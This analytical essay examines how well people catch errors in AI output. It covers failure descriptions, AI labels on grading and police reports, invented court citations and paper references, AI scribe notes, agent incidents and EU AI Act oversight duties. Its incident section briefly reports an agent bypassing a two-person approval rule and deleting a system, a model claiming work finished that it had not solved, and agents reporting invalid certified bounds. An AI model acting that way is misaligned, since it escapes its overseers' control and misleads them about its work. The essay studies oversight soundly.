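In the review and bird tasks, people with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers. In the satellite task, people were already right about 90 percent of the time without help, and neither form of help made a significant difference. How much people said they trusted the AI did not change significantly in any task.

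In the review task, most of the gain from the descriptions came from people following the AI more often on items without a description, where it was usually right. People did no better on the items with one, so the descriptions did not mainly help them catch errors. Following the AI more often was useful here, but it would become a problem if the AI had a weakness that nobody had described.

The descriptions did help people tell two kinds of woodpecker apart. People could do this fairly well alone, did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and recovered when they learned that the AI often confused the two, because they knew from the description what to look at again. For a fake review, "the model is 20% accurate for this type" gave them no feature to inspect. Reversing the AI's answer would have been right 80 percent of the time, but people evidently didn't do so consistently. Blanchard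 and colleagues write that this study showed people checking errors better across three tasks, which overstates its results.

People can also apply a failure description to the wrong cases. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people where GPT-3.5 tended to succeed and fail on exam questions. Eighteen got better at predicting when it would fail. Their accuracy rose from 60 to 92 percent on elementary mathematics, but fell from 50 to 8 percent on machine learning and from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios. The researchers think people matched some questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. The study had no control group, and everyone saw the same questions before and after the lesson, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

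An earlier study of the same approach found no improvement in people's final answers. Stringham and colleagues argue that this was the wrong test, because someone may know that the AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. That is a fair defence of the lesson, but an officer who distrusts a payment still has to work out the correct payment.

They also propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of the system's errors that fit the pattern, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong outputs that fit it divided by the number of right ones that do. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 37.6 percent of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2 percent. If better models make more scattered mistakes, failure descriptions will help less as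 models improve, though two models are not much evidence.

Unlike confidence figures, records of past errors can reveal mistakes the model was sure about, because an audit can find them. Suppose the insurer's audits show that the agent often uses an expired policy for customers who have recently renewed. Among 1,000 recommendations, 150 concern such customers, and 40 of those are wrong. That is 40 of the 100 errors, with an error ratio of 40/110, or 0.36. If officers check all 150 and another 50 at random, they will find about 44 errors. This is slightly fewer than with the confidence score that reached 50, but for 40 of them the officers know to open the renewal and compare the excess. Someone has to keep the record up to date, because once a developer fixes the search, officers who still follow it will check 150 claims that are no more likely to be wrong than any others.

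## Does a reviewer judge differently when told that AI made the work?

Telling people that AI made a piece of work can change how they judge it, but not always in the same direction. In one experiment, teachers corrected an unfairly low mark less when they thought an AI had given it. In another, readers thought less of an essay once they knew ChatGPT had generated it.

A reviewer who is told that AI made a piece of work might check it more closely, knowing that AI makes mistakes, or might defer to it, thinking of a machine as competent and impartial. To find out which happens, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only what reviewers are told about who made it.

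### The same wrong mark under two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 working teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI grading system had.

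The mark was always either too harsh or too lenient. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Proposed mark of 5 | Fair mark | Distance left, human label | Distance left, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
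|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

In the harsh version, the AI label left teachers further from the fair mark. The proposed mark was three points off, and teachers who thought a colleague had set it ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, although they could have worked out the fair mark from the list in front of them. The AI label added 0.30 points to that error, or 22 percent, after adjusting for teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. The plain averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14 percent. The effect is statistically significant but small beside the error that remained under either label.

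In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers defer to an AI when it is strict but not when it is generous. I am less sure that they don't defer to a generous AI, because the interval for the lenient version is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. If we treat the two estimates as independent, they differ by 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.28, so the difference could be due to chance. However, the researchers report a significant difference when they analyse both versions together.

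The researchers' explanation is that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. After giving their mark, teachers rated the grader on five qualities, including ability and responsibility for its decisions. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for about 73 percent of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47 percent. These percentages add up to more than 100 because the two ratings overlap and the researchers calculated each separately.

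But the paper contradicts itself on this point. In its analysis of the harsh version, the AI label raised perceived ability, and teachers who thought the grader more able corrected less of the error. Elsewhere, the paper reports that teachers rated the AI as *less* able than the human grader in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. If that is right, perceived ability should have led them to correct the AI more. The order of the questions is also a problem because, as the technology news site Silicon Canals notes, teachers who had accepted a mark might then have rated its source highly to justify their decision. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the label mattered for harsh marks, but weak evidence of why.

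In the harsh version, the effect was significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology. It was close to zero among the others, but the groups' intervals overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. The teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5.

Every proposed mark was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label would also have made teachers more likely to keep a correct one. It also had no group without a label, so teachers may have deferred to the AI or been unusually ready to correct a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a further experiment that includes both good and bad AI advice.

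### Police reports with no label

Without a label, reviewers may be unable to tell which work is AI-assisted. Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 92 police supervisors, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years, to review reports from an earlier field trial. They made 354 evaluations of 80 reports. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One, an Axon product that drafts reports from body-camera audio.

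The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying which reports were AI-assisted (AUC 0.50), even though those reports used more complex language and were measurably harder to read.

Yet they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). The estimated drop would move a report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The AI-assisted reports also got lower average ratings on the other five qualities, though the overall quality score did not differ reliably. Supervisors approved about 22 percent of each kind.

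The accuracy result needs some caution because accuracy was one of six qualities rated. As in the example of the 20 regions, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference among six independent ratings about 26 percent of the time. Adams and colleagues also note that all six differences went the same way, which would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. But both calculations assume the ratings are independent, and a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities at once.

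### Why lower ratings did not mean fewer approvals

If supervisors approved only the 22 percent of reports that seemed most accurate, and the ratings followed a normal curve, the cut-off would be 0.77 standard deviations above the average. A fall from the 50th to the 36th percentile is 0.36 standard deviations, so an AI-assisted report would have to be 1.13 standard deviations above the average AI-assisted report to pass. About 13 percent of AI-assisted reports would pass.

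So approvals should have fallen by about nine points, but they didn't fall at all. Chance may be part of the reason. If the evaluations were spread evenly over the reports, about 88 were of AI-assisted reports, and the difference in approval rates has a standard error of about five points. Chance could easily hide a true fall of four or five points, though it would rarely hide one of nine.

Supervisors also weigh more than accuracy when they approve a report. If accuracy is only a small part of the decision, a modest drop in it will hardly affect the result. Higher scores on other qualities can't have made up for the lower accuracy, since the AI-assisted reports did no better on any of the six qualities. Supervisors also rated these reports as less complete, and still approved them as often as the others. Adams and colleagues blame the standards that supervisors use, which give no weight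 to needless complexity and don't catch information that the software could never have had.

I think a simpler explanation also matters, which is that each supervisor saw too few reports to notice the lower accuracy. Each evaluated about four, of which on average only one was AI-assisted, and the difference appears when we average hundreds of ratings. A supervisor who finds one report slightly less convincing than another also has no particular sentence to send back for correction. Similarly, each doctor in the heart-sound study saw too few cases to be sure that the AI was failing.

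The ACLU finds the ratings reassuring and writes that experienced police managers "seem to recognize" the AI-assisted reports as a step backwards. That is hard to reconcile with the approvals. A manager's doubts about a report don't protect the people named in it if the manager makes the same decision anyway.

### What only the recording could settle

The supervisors had not been at the incidents, so their ratings measure how accurate a report seemed to them. The AI-assisted reports may have contained more errors, or they may have been just as accurate but seemed less so because of their long words. Finding out would require comparing each report with the body-camera recording and counting the correct, incorrect and missing details. Without that comparison, nobody can calculate the supervisors' detection rate or tell whether the 22 percent they approved were the better reports.

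Even the recording would leave out some of what the officer perceived. Ian Adams, a criminologist and co-author of the police study, argues in *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast from the research institute RTI International, that a report is a collection of facts that the officer perceived or reported. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, gives examples of such facts, including a witness who sweats and keeps looking around. Software that works from a transcript of the audio can't include these details, and a supervisor who reads only the report can't tell that they are missing.

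An officer who was at the incident could add what the draft leaves out, but the draft may affect what that officer remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, and the experiment continued a day later. Spearing and colleagues told a psychology conference in May 2026 that errors in an AI-generated report distorted participants' memory of the incident, and that actively reviewing the report only partly protected against this.

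Developers' studies of AI police reports have left out accuracy, so a fluent report with the wrong street in it could do well on every quality they covered. In Axon's *Draft One* quality study, 24 experts compared reports without knowing which were AI-assisted. They rated the AI-assisted ones higher on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), which presents another drafting system, lists the same five qualities for its blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports.

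### Sceptics miss fewer errors

People's general opinion of AI predicts some of the difference in how they respond to work they are told AI made. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", though the researchers had chosen the figures. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation, and they had little reason to connect the survey with the task.

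People with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The 1,554 people who had not taken the survey missed errors about as often as those who liked AI, which suggests that ordinary recruits are closer to that group.

The survey came before the task, so the task can't have shaped the answers. That is an advantage over studies that survey people afterwards, such as *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which found that people who had accepted more of an AI's biased advice were also more likely to trust AI in healthcare. But researchers can't assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that help them check figures.

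The sceptics' higher accuracy may also depend on how often the AI was wrong. Beck and colleagues scored the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. At that error rate, a reviewer who catches one more percentage point of the wrong figures can flag 1.3 points more of the correct ones without losing accuracy. If only one figure in ten were wrong, that allowance would fall to 0.11 points. An insurer that picked sceptical claims officers would probably catch more wrong payments, but it might hold up so many correct ones that overall accuracy fell.

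Detection also depended heavily on the kind of error. Reviewers caught 82 percent of figures with wrong digits and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but 31 percent of errors that they had to apply the reporting rules to see. Taking a figure from the wrong year or category resembles taking an excess from last year's policy, except that these reviewers had the whole table on the screen.

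Participants who had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did seeing three wrong figures at the start.

### Deference or suspicion?

The effect of telling reviewers that AI made the work varies, but they show suspicion most clearly when they rate quality. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), readers gave essays and stories lower ratings when told that ChatGPT had generated some of the content. When ChatGPT had only edited the text, telling readers so lowered their ratings of stories but not of essays.

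People can think less of a text and still believe it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed policy arguments to 1,601 Americans. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that the arguments moved readers' views by almost ten percentage points on average. Labels naming an AI or a human expert as the author made no difference to how persuasive the arguments were, although most readers believed the labels. Policy opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so the study didn't test how well readers find errors.

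Some evidence also suggests that people don't generally defer to AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and did no better on average with them than without. The radiologists always knew the advice came from an AI, so the study measures how they used it, not the effect of labeling it as AI-produced.

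The average effect of an AI label could be near zero because reviewers react to it in opposite ways. Reviewers learn from the label only that AI was involved and must decide for themselves what that implies, so enthusiasts might check the work less carefully and sceptics more carefully. The larger effect among Greek teachers who were confident with technology fits this idea, but testing it would take an experiment that measures reviewers' attitudes first and then varies the label on both correct and incorrect work.

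### What the label leaves out

A label would give the claims officer no new information, because she already knows that an AI wrote every page she reviews. It would be more useful to a police supervisor who receives both AI-written and human-written reports and can't tell them apart by reading. If the supervisor knows that the software had only the audio, seeing the label is a reason to ask the officer what the microphone didn't pick up.

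Utah and California require police to disclose when AI helped write a report, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. But a disclosure line doesn't show which sentences the AI wrote. The digital rights group EFF found that there was often no way to tell with Draft One, which discards the AI's draft once the officer closes the window.

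The line also doesn't show how the software was told to write. Adams explains in the RTI podcast that an AI-drafted report is produced from the transcript or notes, the vendor's instructions to the model, and the model itself. The officer can see only the transcript or notes. An instruction to leave out anything the transcript doesn't state clearly, for instance, would affect every report from that vendor, but a supervisor would see the same line with or without it.

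## What gets past approval in courts, clinics and software teams?

At work, people approve many of the same faults that reviewers miss in experiments, along with some that a single search would have exposed. Several of the best-documented cases were discovered only because someone outside the approval process checked. These cases show what can get past approval, but not how often this happens.

### Invented cases in court

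Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, with enough detail for a reader to look each one up. AI models sometimes produce convincing citations to decisions that no court made. An invented case is easy to expose, because the reader only has to search for it.

Invented cases got past both a lawyer and a judge in a divorce in the US state of Georgia. The wife asked the trial court to reopen the divorce, arguing that a published notice was not a proper way to inform her. The court refused. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia found that the refusal relied on cases that did not exist. It cancelled the order, sent the matter back for a new hearing and penalised the lawyer. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that the cases had first appeared in a filing, so the lawyer who filed it and the judge who relied on it had both accepted them. Either could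 have looked the cases up, but the error came to light only on appeal.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, describes the best-known example. In 2023, two lawyers in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

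Sometimes people may rely on AI text without having set out to use AI. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor in England who cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

Reviewers may also be unable to see what the AI was asked to do. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on an assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother. The officer asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement, one that would secure the highest sentence. Nobody could have seen that request by reading the statement. The Court of Appeal let the four-year sentence stand, but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

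The number of known cases has grown quickly. The first two counts below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from Charlotin's own page, and the latest exact figure from the software vendor Vaquill.

| Date | Decisions in Charlotin's database | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
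| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 decisions, 1,492 came from the United States. The number added each day rose sharply and then levelled off at about five. The levelling off doesn't mean lawyers have stopped getting worse at checking, because the number also depends on how many people use AI, how often courts write about the problem and how quickly Charlotin finds their decisions.

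Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). No lawyer had approved those filings, and the people who did may not have known how to look up a case.

Lawyers who check one AI tool's work with another can also miss errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in specialised legal research tools, which retrieve real documents before they answer. Those tools have probably improved since, but searching the court's own records is still more reliable.

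### Invented references in published research

Reviewers for scientific conferences see a finished paper and its references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, contained invented references (about 1 percent). Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, and a later analysis found the invented references.

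Other counts also show that the problem is real, but they differ on its size. Naito cites research by Russinovich and colleagues (2026), who found at least two *likely* invented references in about one in twenty papers accepted at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2025. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference, half of them from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed invented references at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

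Part of the disagreement arises because invented references are hard to tell from badly copied ones. The computing-education researchers started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented. One of the 30 had the title of a real paper and the right conference, but every author was wrong and the page number was impossible. Someone who searched only for the title would have found a paper and stopped checking.

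Automated checks can also create the errors they are meant to count. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its first version's estimate that 17 percent of citations in AI survey papers could not be traced. The software that read the PDF files had run identifiers into the following text, removed spaces from titles and treated pieces of tables as references, and the results looked like invented citations.

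We can't calculate the reviewers' detection rate from these counts without knowing how many of the 21,575 papers *submitted* to NeurIPS contained invented references. If about 1 percent did, or 216 papers, review made no difference, because accepted papers had the same rate. If 1,000 did, papers with invented references were much less likely to be accepted than others. Even then, reviewers might have rejected them for other weaknesses without noticing the references.

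### More papers than readers

Invented references may be the easiest fault to remove. Gusev and Bernal Neira, whose agents produced research faster than the two could read it, cite an audit of 49 papers by ScientistTwo, another AI research system. ScientistTwo checks references as part of its process, and the audit found no invented ones among 1,814.

Someone still has to read the work to find other faults. ScientistTwo produced 86 papers, and human reviewers read 33 of them. In a few weeks, the agents run by Gusev and Bernal Neira produced enough material for 45 potential papers and eight proposed experimental programmes. At three working days each, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check all 53. The researchers consider three days short for a careful check.

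The agents in their project reported certified bounds (proved limits on the best possible answer) for 269 of 289 test problems. A person who saw only that figure would have had no reason to doubt it. A second program had checked the proofs, but a later audit by other agents found that the program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs and a new run, the figure was 203. Nobody showed that any of the original bounds was false, but some of the proofs were invalid.

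Agents found all the errors that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of in this material, before any person had looked. That doesn't show that agents review better than people, since nobody had people review the same material independently. People may also be reading less of the submitted work than one would assume from the number of reviews. Naito cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21 percent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another AI conference.

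### What doctors change in AI-drafted notes

Clinics offer better evidence than courts because their software can keep both the draft and the note the doctor signed. The drafts come from *AI scribes*, which record and transcribe a consultation, then summarise it as a clinical note. Unlike the claims officer, the doctor who approves the note was present, so she can check it against her own memory.

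In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian health system. They grouped the changes into 713 edits, some of which concerned several subjects. Forty percent concerned tests, procedures or orders, 30 percent symptoms, 27 percent medication and 26 percent diagnoses. One clinician corrected "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 milligrams. Others softened claims, for example from "due to" to "likely due to". Changes to terminology and style were much less common.

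So clinicians do more than tidy the wording. But Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that someone had edited, so they can't say how often clinicians approve a draft unchanged. They also had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. Some edits may have added detail a specialist wanted rather than correcting an error.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at another Californian health system that estimated how often an AI scribe's drafts were wrong. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes and themselves assessed 356 of the drafts.

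| Error in the draft | Share of the 356 notes |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% |
| Contained something invented | 11.5% |
| Wrongly included or misattributed something that was said | 9.3% |
| Any error that risked serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

In one draft, the scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. In another, it wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

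The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 14.9 percent of the notes untouched. Leaving a note untouched does not imply carelessness, because 68 percent of the assessed drafts had no reported problem. The differences between physicians are more striking, with one changing an average of 1.9 percent of the words and another 69.3 percent.

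If the assessed notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error. Taylor and colleagues studied the drafts, not the final versions, so we don't know how many of those errors remained in the signed notes. The true error rates may also be higher than reported, because the physicians assessed their own patients' notes and could report only the errors they noticed.

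### An invented splint

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented procedure from draft to final note. Six emergency physicians in Seoul each wrote discharge notes for the same 50 past cases in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, they repeated the cases in a different order, editing drafts written by a small language model. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

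An audit of the 50 drafts found one invented claim, that staff had applied a splint and a dressing, when they had done neither. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This detection rate is much higher than in the simulation with patient messages, where physicians caught at most a third of the serious errors. But it is based on one error and six physicians, so its 95 percent interval runs from 36 to nearly 100 percent. The physicians had also written up the same cases by hand earlier, which doctors at work would not have done.

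The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues checked the physicians' handwritten notes for the missing items, and 21 of the 36 notes (58 percent) left out the same item. They conclude that most of the missing items were probably unimportant. They may be right, but in the other 15 notes a physician had thought the item worth including. The researchers do not report whether those physicians put it back when they edited the draft, so it is unclear whether the draft made them forget it.

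There is some evidence that the drafts influenced what physicians wrote. For five of the six, the edited note was closer in wording to the AI's draft than to the note that physician had written by hand for the same case. Independent raters also judged the unedited drafts slightly more complete than the edited notes (4.34 out of 5 compared with 4.23) and slightly more correct (4.45 compared with 4.38). The physicians shortened the notes and probably sometimes cut something useful. The rating differences were not significant when the researchers counted only each rater's first assessment of a case.

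### Why a missing item is harder to see

A physician who read about the invented splint in the note could question it and check the record. When the scribe omits something, no sentence prompts the physician to check, so the physician has to remember what should be there. Checking thoroughly for omissions would mean going back through the whole consultation, most of which the scribe was right to leave out.

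What counts as an omission also depends on judgement. The review *For the record* cites a comparison in which only 35.8 percent of statements were consistent across scribes' notes on the same consultation. It also cites a direct comparison in which AI left out less than clinicians but invented more. A physician could therefore approve a note that omits something because she would have left it out too.

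Omissions are more common than inventions but less likely to be serious. *For the record* reports omissions in 3.45 percent of transcript sentences and inventions in 1.47 percent of note sentences. Researchers classed 16.7 percent of the omissions and 44 percent of the inventions as capable of major harm. Serious omissions therefore affect about 0.6 percent of transcript sentences, and serious inventions about 0.6 percent of note sentences. Transcripts usually contain more sentences than notes, so serious omissions are probably more numerous.

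The most encouraging figure in the same review, a fall in significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after human review, comes from speech recognition, an older technology. That software transcribes speech word for word, so its typical error is a wrong word, which a reader may spot. A scribe also omits some of what was said, so the figure should not be used to estimate how well doctors correct scribes' notes.

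### Code, reports and 695 incidents

The most useful figures on software review would be how long people spend reviewing agent-written changes, how many they approve without comment and how many defects appear after the changes go live. Each would need careful interpretation. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have ignored it or tested it for an hour and found nothing wrong. The defect count would include only defects that someone noticed and traced back to the change.

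An agent's statement that it has finished is not enough to show that it solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes tests in which one model submitted work in every trial but, according to an independent check, solved the task in only 44 percent.

Patent offices provide some field evidence on reviewing time, though it predates current AI. Naito cites research on examiners who had less time for each application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

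*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest collection of AI agent failures in real use, with 695 incidents from two public databases sorted into 12 overlapping types. In 224 incidents (32 percent), people could not tell where information came from, whether the system had generated or retrieved it, or whether anyone had checked it. The researchers call this *unclear provenance*. In 152 incidents (22 percent), nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people.

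In 184 of the 224 incidents with unclear provenance, a person was involved each time the system contributed, typically reading a single piece of content with a false source attached. But the origin is harder to trace when a system works autonomously, because the reader sees only the last of many steps.

Three incidents show how differently approval can fail:

- Deloitte delivered a report costing A$440,000 to an Australian government department, with invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication.
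- An agent from Lovable, whose software builds apps, wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so that it blocked the people it should have let in. More than 170 apps went live with the fault, and one exposed 18,697 user records. No check in the building or publishing process had caught it.
- Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. It deleted and rebuilt part of a system, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

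Reviewers of the Deloitte report could have looked up the references. The reversed access check was visible in the code, but someone testing the software would have found it only by trying to get in as a person who should be refused. In the Kiro case, the required second approval never took place, so a better reviewer would have made no difference.

### What the record of incidents leaves out

A lawyer who deletes an invented case before filing leaves no trace in Charlotin's database. The known incidents are errors that got past review and that someone later found and reported. If *V* is the number of outputs, *s* the share of missed errors that later become public, and *p* and *D* are again the share of wrong outputs and the detection rate, then:

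Known incidents = *V* × *p* × (1 − *D*) × *s*

Very different situations can produce the same number of known incidents:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share wrong | 10% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 98% |
| Missed errors | 500 | 200 |
| Share of missed errors made public | 20% | 50% |
| Known incidents | 100 | 100 |

Reviewers miss half the errors in the first case and hardly any in the second, but a newspaper would report 100 incidents either way. For court filings, nobody knows any of the four quantities on the right side of the formula. Naito describes a similar problem within organisations, which see only the errors their reviewers catch. If reviewers become less careful, the number of recorded errors falls, and managers may conclude that the AI has improved.

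The share of errors that becomes public also depends on their type. In court, the opposing lawyer is paid to find mistakes, and an invented case is easy to prove, but a real case that weakens the client's argument is much harder to recognise as an AI error. Invented references are likewise easier to search for in thousands of papers than a badly chosen test or a missing result. Invented sources may dominate the record partly because they are easier to find.

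Even errors that become public don't all reach incident databases. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents with "agent" in the title from one database with 16 from another, and found only six in both. If the two databases had collected incidents independently, we could estimate the total as 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53, compared with the 30 they list between them. The true total is probably higher, because both rely heavily on news reports and so tend to pick up the same stories.

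Wang and colleagues' search also missed incidents. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had not selected and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that about 230 of the 2,775 did. They rightly treat their counts as a description of what people have reported, not of how often each failure happens. Neither database records whether there was an approval step or how many actions the agent took after a person last had input.

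Some recorded AI incidents may not involve AI at all. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a Nebraska case in which a lawyer admitted citing two nonexistent cases but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not determine where the fake citations came from, yet a tracker of AI incidents included the lawyer's case. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) more accurately labels its cases "suspected and confirmed".

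### Where practice and experiments differ

The field evidence agrees with the experiments on some points. Experts do not always catch fabrications, since judges and AI researchers accepted invented sources. Omissions are a recurring problem in clinical notes, as they were when physicians reviewed patient messages. The Lovable fault resembles the silent defects in the coding experiment, which passed the automated checks and needed a specific test to expose them.

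Adding reviewers helps little when they all miss the same thing, as with the timetable error in the coding experiment. Each NeurIPS paper had three to five reviewers, but if none of them looked up the references, having several reviewers didn't help catch invented ones. The invented references in accepted papers are consistent with that explanation, but it can't be confirmed without knowing how common they were among submissions.

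Clinicians appear to edit AI drafts more often at work than in the experiment with patient messages. In the experiment, between 35 and 45 percent of physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged, whereas physicians in the Californian pilot left only 14.9 percent of all drafts unchanged. The pilot physicians had met the patients and had volunteered to take part, and a clinical note is longer than a message, so there is more to change. Physicians can also edit a note without finding its errors, for example by rewriting three sentences but leaving a wrong dose in the fourth.

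The field evidence doesn't show whether reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because it doesn't measure that share. Hospitals are best placed to measure it. They could have an independent auditor check drafts against recordings of the consultations, then count how many of the errors found remain in the signed notes. The Californian pilot collected error ratings and editing data but did not match them, which Taylor and colleagues now plan to do.

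## What information should come with an output that a person must approve?

A reviewer needs to know what the AI was asked to do, which sources it used or didn't open, and which checks it skipped. Few rules require anyone to give reviewers this information. Most only require organisations to keep records, which can help investigators later but not the person approving the output.

### What the EU AI Act requires

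Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These systems must be able to log events automatically. Suppliers must explain how accurate the systems are, what their known limits are and how to oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

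The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what those overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. For stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 August 2028. As of that update, the EU had only one of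 the planned standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, so a company designing a screen for overseers has no official standard for what to put on it.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Even an insurer in the EU could probably run the claims agent without meeting any of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, because the Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims for burst pipes.

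### Keeping a record and showing it

Neither article requires overseers to see the logs when they decide. An insurer could meet the duty to keep records by storing every log for six months, even if it gave the claims officer only one page.

A lawyer could argue that someone who sees only finished pages can't monitor a system for anomalies. The heart-sound experiment supports that argument, since most doctors reported no change even when the AI's advice had become entirely wrong. But the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" can be interpreted in different ways, and no court can rule on the question before the duty applies.

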